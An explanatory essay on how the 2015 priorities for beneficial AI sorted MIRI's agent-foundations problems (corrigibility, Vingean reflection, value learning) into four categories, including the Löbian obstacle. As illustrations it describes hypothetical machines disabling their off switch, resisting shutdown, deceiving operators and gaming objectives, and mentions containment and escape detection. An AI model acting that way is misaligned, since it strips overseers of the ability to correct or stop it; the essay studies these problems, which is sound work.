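# How the 2015 priorities for beneficial AI sorted agent-foundations problems into verification, validity, security and control

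## The two documents: who wrote them, when and for whom

AI safety research asks how to build artificial intelligence that does what people want and keeps doing so as it becomes more capable. In the winter of 2014–15, two groups published lists of open problems for the field. In December 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, released a technical agenda on how machines far more capable than any person should reason, accept correction and learn what to value. A month later, Stuart Russell (a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley), Daniel Dewey (a research fellow at Oxford) and Max Tegmark (a physicist at MIT) had a draft of research priorities for AI in general. They cited MIRI's agenda and all six of its supporting papers, and put MIRI's problems under four headings that most computer scientists would recognise: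 verification (proving that a system meets its formal requirements), validity (ensuring a system that meets them has no unwanted behaviour), security (preventing manipulation by unauthorised parties) and control (keeping the ability to intervene once the system is running).

### MIRI's agenda of December 2014

MIRI's stated mission is to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human machines has a positive impact. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it as the Singularity Institute and was still a researcher there when his colleagues Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote the agenda. The agenda came out on 23 December 2014 with a short announcement from MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*.

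The agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), starts from three questions: how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent cooperates while its programmers repair the mistakes they will inevitably make in the first version. Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They also want a theoretical account of why anyone should be confident in the system, because one that merely seems aligned is not enough. The six supporting papers cover one topic each: how an agent can accept correction, what makes a decision a good one, how to reason about facts one has not had time to compute, how to trust a successor smarter than oneself, how to model a world that contains the modeller, and how to learn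 values from people.

People now usually call this the "agent foundations" agenda, but that label came later. On 15 July 2016 MIRI updated its announcement to say that the overview would appear in a 2017 Springer anthology, *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*, under the title "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests". MIRI was about to begin a second agenda, on machine-learning systems, and wanted a title that would distinguish the two.

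The revised paper, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, is easy to misdate because it keeps the old report number, 2014–8, and MIRI's *Agent Foundations* page lists the new title with the year 2014. In the first version, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that it "seems clear" that, barring catastrophe, AI would one day match or exceed human general intelligence. In the revision, they made this conditional on progress continuing unabated. They also renamed the section "The Value Learning Problem" to "Value Specification" and moved their reasons for choosing these problems from the end of the paper to the beginning. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cited the first version under its original title.

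### The conference, the open letter and the priorities

The second document, the priorities paper, came out of a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", according to a notice of 15 January from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 with Tegmark as its president, held the conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people took part over three days. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for it, and CSER, a Cambridge group he also co-founded, helped to organise it.

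An open letter brought the paper to a wider audience. Its signatories recommended more research on making increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", and pointed to the attached paper for examples. The Future of Life Institute's letter has the same title as the paper, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, but is about a page long and contains no research problems of its own. More than 8,000 people signed it, including the leading neural network researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

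The paper exists in two versions. The draft, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), is marked "Last updated January 23, 2015", so signatories who joined earlier that month must have seen a slightly older text. *AI Magazine* printed the finished article in its last issue of 2015. The authors posted it to the preprint server arXiv in February 2016, so some people cite it as a 2016 paper.

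Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) kept the draft's four headings in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* and changed most paragraphs very little. They added a reply to critics who had called their agenda "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously contest". The draft ends with the hope that AI will remain robust and beneficial, "and aligned with human interests". The published conclusion omits that last phrase, which is very close to the title of MIRI's agenda. The omission is weak evidence of a change in position, because the article still has a passage on "aligning" the values of AI systems with human ones and still cites Soares and Fallenstein beside it.

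FLI's companion survey, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, is 34 pages long, against the draft's 12. Its compilers reused most of the draft word for word and added numbered lists of research questions. Some are very specific, such as whether it is safe to copy and paste text from the output of an AI that its builders have sealed off from the world. The survey carries no date. The Future of Life Institute's web page for it (2016) gives 25 January 2016, but that looks like the day somebody uploaded it to a new site.

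The better evidence dates the survey to January 2015. After the conference, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million for research grants, and FLI's *Grants Timeline* (2015) dates the release of the call for proposals to 22 January 2015. The call, FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), recommends the survey as FLI's "most comprehensive list" of example questions. The survey invites "potential grantees" to propose other topics, and its newest references are from January 2015. However, the surviving copy of the call is a web page from December 2015, so someone could have added the recommendation later. Open Philanthropy, which added about $1.2 million to the programme, provides some support for the early date, though it is not decisive. Its staff wrote that FLI published a document "expanding on research priorities" alongside the call. That description fits the survey well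 but does not name it.

### How much the two groups had to do with each other

MIRI had many links to the 2015 priorities. The acknowledgements list Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, among those who gave feedback, along with Hassabis, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz and more than a dozen others. Muehlhauser also signed the open letter, as did Yudkowsky, Soares, Fallenstein and Katja Grace, all of MIRI. Dewey held a fellowship on machine superintelligence at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of MIRI's paper on correction, also worked.

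The survey draws more on MIRI's work. Its compilers thank Soares and MIRI for the technical agenda, Muehlhauser for a list of strategic research projects, and participants in the MIRIxOxford workshop, who had analysed and expanded on MIRI's agenda. They also list Yudkowsky and Grace among those who gave comments.

Where the same problem appears in both documents, it is usually because Russell, Dewey and Tegmark took it from MIRI. They had MIRI's papers, and MIRI's director was among their readers. The 2015 priorities therefore don't independently confirm MIRI's judgement about which problems matter, though it counts for something that a computer scientist of Russell's standing looked at the problems and thought them worth listing.

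### Whom each document was for

Soares and Fallenstein end with a "call to arms", asking for significant research on superintelligence alignment as soon as possible, whether or not it follows their own path. To recruit researchers, MIRI offers its list of open problems as a guide for those "eager to do early work on AI alignment". An Effective Altruism Forum notice of the agenda's release, *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, describes it as written mainly for a technical audience, including AI scientists, so it was not only for insiders. But the argument starts from superintelligence, and a reader who finds that idea far-fetched has little reason to read past the first page.

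Russell, Dewey and Tegmark needed to keep readers who had no view on superintelligence, so they split their paper into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term part opens with jobs, wages and carmakers' liability for accidents with self-driving cars. It then covers the four computer-science headings, with examples such as verified operating systems and the handover between an automated car and its driver. The long-term part applies the same four headings to very capable systems, and it contains all of the paper's citations of MIRI's work. An economist or a roboticist could agree with the short-term part and sign the letter, which does not contain the word "superintelligence". The 8,000 signatures are therefore weak evidence of interest in MIRI's problems.

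In the long-term part, Russell and his co-authors argue that the chance of machines surpassing people at most cognitive tasks need only be "non-negligible" to justify a modest investment, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They add that few researchers would be very confident that the chance is negligible, given the track record of such predictions. The physicist Ernest Rutherford, for example, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. The paper also quotes an earlier panel of AI researchers that reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion (rapid, sustained self-improvement by machines) but still saw value in studying it.

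Both documents quote a 1994 warning by the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni that the public would reject autonomous agents until somebody had a credible way to make them safe. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark use it to explain why industry wants strong guarantees, while Soares and Fallenstein go on to worry about the reverse: "what if society fails to reject systems that are unsafe?"

### Some terms

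Both documents are about *agents*, systems that perceive an environment and act in it. Soares and Fallenstein adopt the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a *superintelligence* as a system "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The definition concerns only competence, and they see no reason to expect such a machine to have human motives like a lust for power or a sense of fairness.

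A *utility function* is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Since an agent rarely knows exactly what its actions will lead to, it weighs each number by a probability. The *expected utility* of an action *a* is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of the probability of *o* given *a* times the utility of *o*:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

An ideal agent of this kind takes the action with the highest total. Real machines need not have any such function written inside them. The companion survey uses a looser description, in which a system that does very well by some measure can be described as preferring to do well by it, whether or not its designers intended that. The survey uses "goals" to mean the same thing as "preferences".

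An *instrumental subgoal* is something an agent pursues only because it helps with something else. Suppose a machine sorts parcels and its utility is the number sorted by evening. It will sort 100 if left running, but there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody will switch it off first thing in the morning, and then it will sort none. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If it spends a few minutes disabling the switch, it sorts one parcel fewer and its expected utility is 99. The machine therefore disables the switch, even though its utility function has no term for the switch or for its own survival.

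The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Bostrom both argued that subgoals like this one, along with acquiring resources, would arise from a very wide range of goals. Soares and Fallenstein accept this and conclude that most goals would set a superintelligent agent at odds with human interests. Russell and his co-authors more cautiously report the argument as one that others have made, and ask for research into when acquiring resources is the best strategy.

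In logic, a *formal system* consists of a precise language, a set of starting statements (axioms) and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A *proof* is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a computer can check it line by line. MIRI's agenda uses the example of Peano Arithmetic, a standard formal system for the whole numbers. Engineers use formal systems where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software, and Soares and Fallenstein think the same degree of assurance might be desirable when a machine is about to build a more capable successor.

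A formal system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Consistency matters because in ordinary logic an inconsistent system proves every statement, including false ones. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms.

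## The four categories, the three MIRI headings and where each problem went

Each of the four headings in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) stands for one way an AI system may fail to do what people want. Much of the sorting under these headings follows from the fact that a correct proof can still be about the wrong thing.

### The four categories

Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties. It addresses the question "Did I build the system right?" The main example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that manages the hardware for other programs). Its developers checked it mathematically against a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark want similar guarantees for AI. They suggest building agents from separate modules, such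 as a predictive model, a utility function and a learning component, so that engineers can combine guarantees about the parts into a guarantee about the whole.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" identifies two obstacles to verifying AI systems. Ordinary software runs on a machine whose workings its designers know, whereas a robot acts in a world its designers only partly know. Many AI systems also learn, and the existing theorems about learning mostly cover unrealistically simple settings. Even in those settings, the theorems require enormous amounts of data before they guarantee anything useful.

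Validity is the problem of ensuring that a system that meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviours or consequences. Its question is "Did I build the right system?" Software engineers had long paired this question with the one for verification, so most computer scientists would have known the distinction.

Security means preventing intentional manipulation by unauthorised parties. It is the only category in the 2015 priorities without a slogan. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* gives it one in its table of contents, "How can I prevent unauthorized access?", but this is narrower than the definition, because someone can manipulate a system by feeding it misleading inputs without breaking into it.

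Control means keeping meaningful human control over a system once it is running. The slogan is "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" Unlike the other three categories, control assumes that something has already gone wrong.

### What a proof leaves open

To explain validity, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark write down the general form of a proof about an agent:

If the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.

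Here φ (phi) stands for the designers' assumptions about the world, and ψ (psi) for what they require of the system. If engineers prove that a self-driving car will stop within 50 metres whenever the road is dry, then φ is that the road is dry and ψ is that the car stops within 50 metres.

An agent with such a proof can still turn out badly in two ways. First, φ may be false in the real world, so the agent's behaviour violates ψ. For example, the car may meet ice and slide past the 50-metre mark, though the theorem remains true because it doesn't cover driving on ice. Second, the agent may satisfy ψ but produce a result that people find highly undesirable.

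Sometimes a system also does harm while meeting its requirement because an assumption φ is false. Suppose the designers assume that a car's radar reports every obstacle, and require the car to brake only when the radar reports one. If the radar misses a pedestrian, the car meets its requirement by not braking. The requirement would have caused no harm if the assumption had been true.

In other cases the requirement ψ is itself a mistake. The 2015 priorities use an example from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which designers ask a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can empty its own dirt container, so it repeatedly dumps the dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. The designers should have asked for a clean floor. If the floor starts with 10 grams of dirt, a robot that cleans once and stops scores 10, while one that goes on to dump and re-collect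 the same dirt 50 times scores 510 and leaves the floor no cleaner.

No proof would catch this error, because proving that satisfying ψ leads to beneficial behaviour would require a separate formal definition of "beneficial", which nobody has. The problem also arises in ordinary programming. Russell and his co-authors note that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

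In these terms, verification means proving the whole if-then statement, and validity depends on whether φ is true and ψ is worth having. Russell and his co-authors do not extend the scheme to security and control, but doing so is easy. An attacker looks for situations that φ rules out. Russell and his co-authors nearly make this point when they warn that verification cannot remove every security flaw, because it is only as strong as the assumptions beneath the specification. Control is for cases where φ or ψ turns out to be wrong when the system is already running.

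The paper uses the term "validity" more broadly than it defines it. Strictly, a validity failure occurs in a system that meets its requirement, but the paper also counts the car that slides on ice, which does not meet its requirement. In practice the category covers wrong assumptions about the world as well as wrong goals, which left room for most of MIRI's problems.

### MIRI's three headings

Soares and Fallenstein sorted their problems by the qualities they wanted an agent to have. Each of their headings corresponds to one of the three questions at the start of the 2014 agenda.

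*Highly reliable agent designs* is about building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, whether or not those goals are good. The agent should reason well and behave as intended, even in situations its programmers never imagined. Soares and Fallenstein describe the aim as an architecture that is "alignable in the first place". The heading covers four topics: realistic world models, decision theory, logical uncertainty (reasoning about facts the agent has not had time to compute) and Vingean reflection (reasoning about agents smarter than itself).

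They illustrate the need for it with an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell published in 2002. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that tries out many designs and varies the best ones, to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular repeating signal. Instead, the algorithm used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. In the 2015 vocabulary, the designers' φ was false because their model of the board did not include a radio.

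*Error tolerance* covers an agent's cooperation with programmers who are correcting its design. Soares and Fallenstein expect very capable systems to have reasons to deceive or manipulate their operators unless somebody takes special care. They want designs in which those reasons never arise, and don't think it is enough for the attempts to fail.

*Value learning* covers the choice of beneficial goals. Soares and Fallenstein think it implausible that anyone could write out human intentions in full, so they ask how an agent might learn them.

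MIRI treats these as three separate achievements. An agent could reason very well and accept every correction, and still do harm because it has the wrong goals. The 2015 categories describe kinds of failure, and lacking any of the three qualities can lead to the same kind of failure, so no heading in either document corresponds exactly to one in the other.

### The same headings used twice

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark included MIRI's problems in their long-term priorities, which they sorted under the same four headings as the short-term ones. As a result, each of MIRI's problems looks like a harder case of something the reader has already accepted as ordinary computer science.

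For verification, the ordinary case is proving that a program meets its specification. The harder case is proving this for a program that rewrites itself, perhaps many times in succession, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark introduce as a further verification topic "distinctive to long-term concerns". For validity, the ordinary case is a vacuum cleaner, and the harder case is an agent that acts freely across many domains, where a badly chosen goal would do much more harm. In security, the attacker may be the AI system itself, which its builders might have to keep in a "container". In control, the ordinary case is a car returning control to its driver, and the harder case is a system that has reason to avoid being switched off.

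The device works less well in two places, the first of which is validity. The long-term passage on validity includes open problems in the foundations of reasoning and decision, which the short-term passage does not prepare the reader for. Russell and his co-authors try to link the two passages by calling strong guarantees for machine learning "an area we highlighted for short-term validity research", but their short-term discussion of such guarantees comes under verification. The January 2015 draft of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* contains the same mistake. It may be left over from an earlier arrangement, in which case the authors themselves moved material between the two categories.

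The objection is more serious for the second, control, because a harder case may differ in kind. An automated car has no reason to keep the wheel when a driver takes it, whereas Russell and his co-authors say that a goal-directed system "would rationally avoid" being repurposed or deactivated. The companion survey describes an argument by Yudkowsky that the problem changes in nature when AI goes from less capable than people to more capable, a shift it calls the "context change". The survey concludes that experiments alone cannot show that a safety method will work, and that researchers first need deductive arguments that generalise. If that is right, years of good work on handing over the wheel would teach researchers little about corrigibility (not resisting correction or shutdown), although both fall under control.

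### Where each problem went

Soares and Fallenstein label 14 technical problems. The table groups related problems together, giving nine rows. The placements in the 2015 priorities are the same in the draft of 23 January 2015 and the published article.

| Problem in the 2014 agenda | 2014 heading | Place in the 2015 priorities | Place in the companion survey | Wording used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
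| Naturalized induction (how an agent inside the world should learn about it) | Highly reliable agent designs | Validity, without the name | Validity; the name occurs once, under goal stability | Both: how agents "embedded in their environments should reason" |
| Ontology identification (finding what a goal refers to in a new world model) | Highly reliable agent designs | Absent, except through a citation | Name absent; validity includes the related "ontological crisis" | Survey: a world model "which turns out to not be fundamental" |
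| Counterfactuals, general and logical (what would happen if the agent acted otherwise) | Highly reliable agent designs | Validity, without the name | Validity; "logical counterfactuals" under goal stability | Both: "correlations between AI systems' behaviors and those of their environments" |
| Logical uncertainty (two labelled problems) | Highly reliable agent designs | Validity; the name occurs only in a cited title | Validity; the name occurs only in a cited title | Both: "uncertainty over logical consequences of beliefs" |
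| Vingean reflection and the Löbian obstacle (trusting a smarter successor) | Highly reliable agent designs | Verification; "Vingean reflection" occurs only in a cited title, "Löbian obstacle" nowhere | Verification, and again under validity, with the name "Löbian obstacle" | Both: systems that "modify, extend, or improve themselves" |
| Corrigibility | Error tolerance | Control, by name | Control, by name in a subheading | Both: "corrigible systems" |
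| Utility indifference (switching goals on demand without wanting to cause or prevent the switch) | Error tolerance | Control, without the name | Control, without the name | Both: "utility functions or decision processes" that give no reason to avoid shutdown |
| Domesticity (having a low impact on the world) | Error tolerance | Control, by name | Control, by name in the same subheading | Priorities: domestic goals "limited in scope in some way" |
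| Value learning (three labelled problems) | Value learning | Validity; the name occurs only in a cited title | Validity; the name occurs under ethics | Both: systems that "learn or acquire values" |

All the error tolerance problems went to control, and all the value learning problems went to validity. Highly reliable agent designs was the only heading split between categories, with Vingean reflection going to verification and the other three topics to validity.

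Validity covers two kinds of problem that MIRI kept apart, poor reasoning and poor goals, and the 2015 priorities discuss them in neighbouring paragraphs. The φ and ψ scheme could separate them again. Naturalized induction arises because the usual theory of agents falsely assumes that the agent stands outside its world, so it is a problem with φ. Value learning is an attempt to get ψ right. However, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark use the two letters only in the short-term part of their paper and never apply them to MIRI's problems.

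The 2015 priorities dropped most of MIRI's vocabulary. Only corrigibility and domesticity appear under recognisable names, and for domesticity Russell and his co-authors cite Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* rather than MIRI. The idea's role also changed a little. Soares and Fallenstein raise low impact as another route to error tolerance, alongside accepting correction, while Russell and his co-authors list it as a topic for research on systems that gather too many resources. They replaced MIRI's other terms with short descriptions that a computer scientist could follow without having heard of MIRI. The descriptions are fair but incomplete, and a reader would have to look up the citations to learn that each stood for a problem somebody had already stated more exactly.

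Ontology identification received the poorest coverage. The 2015 priorities cite the MIRI report that discusses it, but only to support the sentence about embedded agents, which does not indicate that an agent might have trouble finding the objects of its goals in its own model of the world. Neither 2015 document names the three problems that Soares and Fallenstein label within value learning, either. Both documents also leave unnamed a fifteenth problem, which Soares and Fallenstein call philosophical rather than technical, the question of what one ought to do when uncertain about what one ought to do.

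The companion survey restores some of the problems' names. Under validity, it adds a subsection called "Ensuring goal stability", about whether an AI that improves itself will keep the goals its makers gave it. The subsection names the Löbian obstacle (a limit on how far a formal reasoner can trust a successor that reasons the same way), logical counterfactuals and naturalized induction. It is also the only place in the 2015 documents that names the ontological crisis, in which an agent discovers that the world model behind its goals was wrong. In the 2014 agenda, that phrase appears only in the title of a cited paper.

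This subsection sorts the problems in another way, by whether they threaten an agent's goals as it changes. It also puts self-improvement in two categories, because the compilers kept the verification paragraph from the 2015 priorities. The overlap makes sense because self-improvement raises two questions, and answering one need not settle the other. The verification question is whether an agent can prove things about its successor, and the validity question is whether the successor will still want the right things. The overlap may still be an accident of combining lists from several people.

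None of the 14 problems went to security. The closest the 2014 agenda comes is a remark under error tolerance that research into reliable containment "could also prove fruitful". Containment here means keeping an AI from affecting the outside world, and Soares and Fallenstein were not optimistic about it, since a superintelligent system might use its hardware in ways that nobody anticipated. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark moved containment to security because builders may need to defend against attacks "from within a system". This stretches their definition, because the unauthorised party is now the AI itself. The survey then gave containment and its monitoring five subsections, more than any other category has. These cover software, hardware, the manipulation of human operators, alarms that detect an escape in progress, and ways to detect an intention to deceive.

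### The slogan in MIRI's 2017 abstract

MIRI explained its three headings in language close to the 2015 slogans in the agenda's abstract in the 2017 anthology. Highly reliable agent designs concern how to ensure "that we built the right system". Error tolerance concerns how to ensure that the inevitable flaws are "manageable and correctable", and value specification concerns whether the system pursues "the right sorts of objectives".

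The 2014 text contains no such phrase about the right system. Soares and Fallenstein had both signed the open letter that pointed to the 2015 priorities, so they probably had the validity slogan in mind. But they may have taken the phrase straight from software engineering, where it was already common.

Soares and Fallenstein had said in 2014 that confidence in a system requires understanding "precisely what problem the system is intended to solve", and they thought theorists could work on this part before anyone had built such a system. That question is about which system to build, and it comes before whether the builders carried out the plan correctly. This would explain the choice of heading, which is odd at first sight. If MIRI's first heading is about pursuing given goals reliably, "Did I build the system right?" looks like the better match, and "the right system" would suit value specification.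 On this reading, the gloss agrees with Russell, Dewey and Tegmark about the three topics they put under validity, but disagrees with them about Vingean reflection, which they put under verification.

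## Vingean reflection under verification

Vingean reflection, the one MIRI topic that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark put under verification, concerns an agent that builds a smarter agent or turns itself into one. In the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein suggest that people may never write a superintelligent program directly, and may instead write a generally intelligent one that creates or becomes something superintelligent. The outcome would then depend on how well the first system reasons about its successors.

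They argue that existing methods of program verification could show that a "smart" military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Verifying an artificial general that runs an entire war would be a different problem, because a general has far more freedom to act and can come up with strategies nobody expected.

### Trusting a successor one cannot predict

The most direct way to judge a plan is to work out what will happen at each step, but a parent agent (one that is about to create a successor) cannot do this if the successor will be smarter than it is. If the parent could compute what the successor would do in every situation it might meet, the successor would not be any smarter than the parent.

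Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this observation the Vingean principle in 2013, after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who had emphasised how hard it is for people to predict smarter-than-human machines. A parent that respects the principle has to rely on general facts about its successor. Similarly, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict all its moves, since that would have let them play world-class chess themselves, but they knew from its code that it would try to win.

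In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent can reason reliably about a smarter agent in this abstract way. They start with formal logic because it gives high assurance, although they expect most of a real agent's reasoning to be uncertain.

### The Löbian obstacle

Fallenstein and Soares had already worked through the problem in a simple model in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014). Their agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it does not fully trust. The component can propose another action, but it must supply a proof, in some formal system T, that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, or the default if it is not. As long as T proves only true statements, the agent always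 does at least as well in expectation as its default.

Now suppose the clever component proposes switching on a successor that has the same design and also uses T. The parent needs a proof that this is at least as good as doing nothing. It cannot go through the successor's actions one by one, so the natural argument is:

1. The successor will depart from its own default only if T proves that the new action is at least as good.
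2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes will be at least as good as its default.

If the successor's default is as good as the parent's, the parent has its proof. Step 1 is easy, because the parent can read it off the successor's code. The trouble is in step 2. Write □*p* for "T proves *p*", where *p* is any statement. Step 2 then becomes:

□*p* → *p*, for every statement *p*

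The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system can prove very little of this kind about itself. His theorem covers any formal system T that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list:

If T proves □*p* → *p*, then T proves *p*.

In other words, T can prove "if I prove *p*, then *p* is true" only when it can prove *p* anyway. The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency:

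1. Suppose T proves □*p* → *p*. Add "not *p*" to T as an extra axiom and call the result T*.
2. T* proves "not *p*". Since it also proves □*p* → *p*, it proves "not □*p*", which means that T does not prove *p*.
3. If T does not prove *p*, then adding "not *p*" to T causes no contradiction. So T* has proved that T* is consistent.
4. By Gödel's result, T* must be inconsistent.
5. Since adding "not *p*" to T produces a contradiction, T proves *p*.

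Let *p* be the statement 0 = 1. If T proves that everything it proves is true, then it proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T then proves 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so the agent could find a "proof" that any action is a good one. If T is consistent, it cannot prove step 2, and the parent cannot approve the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. They were looking for "tiling" agents, which approve successors of their own kind, so that the design repeats over time as a tile repeats across a floor.

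Limiting the parent's trust in T to claims about which actions are good, and not about arithmetic, does not help. Fallenstein and Soares show that if T included even this limited trust in its own proofs, it would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default. A robot whose default is to stand still would have a proof that driving off a roof is no worse. *Working through a small tiling result* gives a smaller example, in which a program is "good" if it takes a chocolate and accepts only good successors. To accept itself as a successor, the program would have to prove that whatever T proves to be good is good. In particular, it would have to prove that T never proves this of a program that refuses the chocolate, which is certainly not good. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove a falsehood.

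The obstacle also stops an agent that keeps its own code. In the model, leaving its code unchanged is also a choice about its future self, so the agent cannot justify that by this argument either. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a well-known earlier design, has the same difficulty. It rewrites itself when it has a proof that rewriting is better than not rewriting. Fallenstein and Soares point out that it cannot approve a new Gödel machine that uses the same proof system. It can also have trouble proving that any action is strictly better than carrying on as it is. It cannot prove that its own proof system is consistent, and an inconsistent future self might "verify" any policy, including by luck the best one.

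Real machines have limited time, but limiting the length of proofs does not by itself remove the problem for an agent that must trust its successor, because a bounded version of Löb's theorem still applies. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states this version, after work by Andrew Critch. Suppose T can show, for every large enough limit *k*, that if *p* has a proof no longer than *k* then *p* is true. Then for every large enough *k*, T proves *p* within the limit. (In general *p* may itself mention *k*.) The theorem is useful in game theory because it lets two copies of a program that cooperates only on proof of the other's cooperation find the proofs they need.

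### Three self-modifications with weaker systems

Löb's theorem applies to a system that proves its own reliability, and there is nothing wrong with a stronger system proving the reliability of a weaker one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used this to get past the obstacle a limited number of times. Let T0 be some standard system, such as the usual axioms of set theory, and build three more on top of it:

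- T1 is T0 plus the axioms "whatever T0 proves is true".
- T2 is T1 plus the axioms "whatever T1 proves is true".
- T3 is T2 plus the axioms "whatever T2 proves is true".

An agent that starts with T3 can then modify itself three times.

| Version of the agent | System it uses | Strongest system in the list that it can trust |
|---|---|---|
| Original | T3 | T2 |
| After the first modification | T2 | T1 |
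| After the second | T1 | T0 |
| After the third | T0 | None |

The original agent uses its axioms about T2 in step 2 of the argument to approve a successor that reasons in T2. This second version approves a third that reasons in T1, and the third approves a fourth that reasons in T0. The fourth version has no such axioms, so it cannot use the same argument to approve any successor, even a copy of itself.

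This approach has several drawbacks. The designers must decide in advance how many modifications there will be, and a longer chain only delays the point at which they run out. They also have to believe every axiom in T3 before they switch the agent on. Fallenstein and Soares, whose example starts from T7 and allows seven rewrites, note that these systems are consistent if one accepts a standard extra assumption about very large infinite sets, which mathematicians also use to show that ordinary set theory is consistent. Finally, the successors can prove less even as they become smarter in other ways. The last version may be far quicker and more inventive than the original agent, but unlike the original, it cannot prove that T0 is consistent.

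### The procrastination paradox

An agent can fail by trusting its successors too readily, and a simple example shows this without formal systems. Suppose an agent's only goal is that a certain button gets pressed, no matter when or by whom or what. At each moment it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing it faces the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next moment it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that the button gets pressed either way, so it can wait. The agent reasons this way at every moment and never presses the button.

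Yudkowsky described this procrastination paradox in 2013. An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory avoids it because the agent cannot prove that its later arguments will be correct. It therefore has no proof that would justify waiting, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that set theory avoids the paradox because of the Löbian obstacle, and that a good way around the obstacle must also avoid the paradox.

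One reader of the discussion *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* doubted that there was a problem to solve, because the agent's argument needs a chain of successors with no last member. If the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds in an ordering that must eventually run out, some agent in the chain will press the button. This is correct, and the chain from T3 to T0 is such an ordering, since the agent can put off pressing the button only until its levels of trust run out. But a chain like this allows only a fixed number of modifications, a limit the designers wanted to avoid.

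Fallenstein found a more promising approach in 2013. It uses an endless sequence of systems, each of which can prove that the next one is right about a limited class of statements. In these statements, some computer-checkable condition holds at every moment, for example that the AI has not destroyed the world by time 1, by time 2 and so on. An agent that moves along the sequence can justify any number of rewrites. "The button will get pressed at some point" is not a statement of this form, so this kind of trust does not give the agent a reason to wait. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that add up utility over time and give later moments less weight.

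*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a report from a summer workshop at MIRI, calls these solutions "by no means satisfactory", even though they deal with both the obstacle and the paradox. They solved the example problems that researchers had, which made their remaining flaws harder to see.

### The sentence in the 2015 priorities

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark describe the Löbian obstacle in one sentence. They write that a strong enough formal system cannot establish "in the obvious way" that "functionally similar formal systems" are accurate, because by Gödel's theorem it would then be inconsistent.

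The sentence is compressed, but careful enough that a logician could reconstruct the obstacle from it. "In the obvious way" refers to the argument that includes step 2, so the sentence is compatible with less obvious methods such as Fallenstein's sequence. "Functionally similar" excludes much weaker systems, so the sentence is also compatible with the descending chain. Russell and his co-authors add that nobody yet knows whether the problem can be overcome, or whether other methods of similar strength will run into it.

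Russell and his co-authors cite two works for the sentence: a 2013 preprint by the mathematician Nik Weaver and MIRI's supporting paper on Vingean reflection. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced the MIRI paper on 15 January 2015 as about "Self-Improving Agents". The citation has "Self-Modifying Agents" and the year 2014, so it probably comes from an earlier version.

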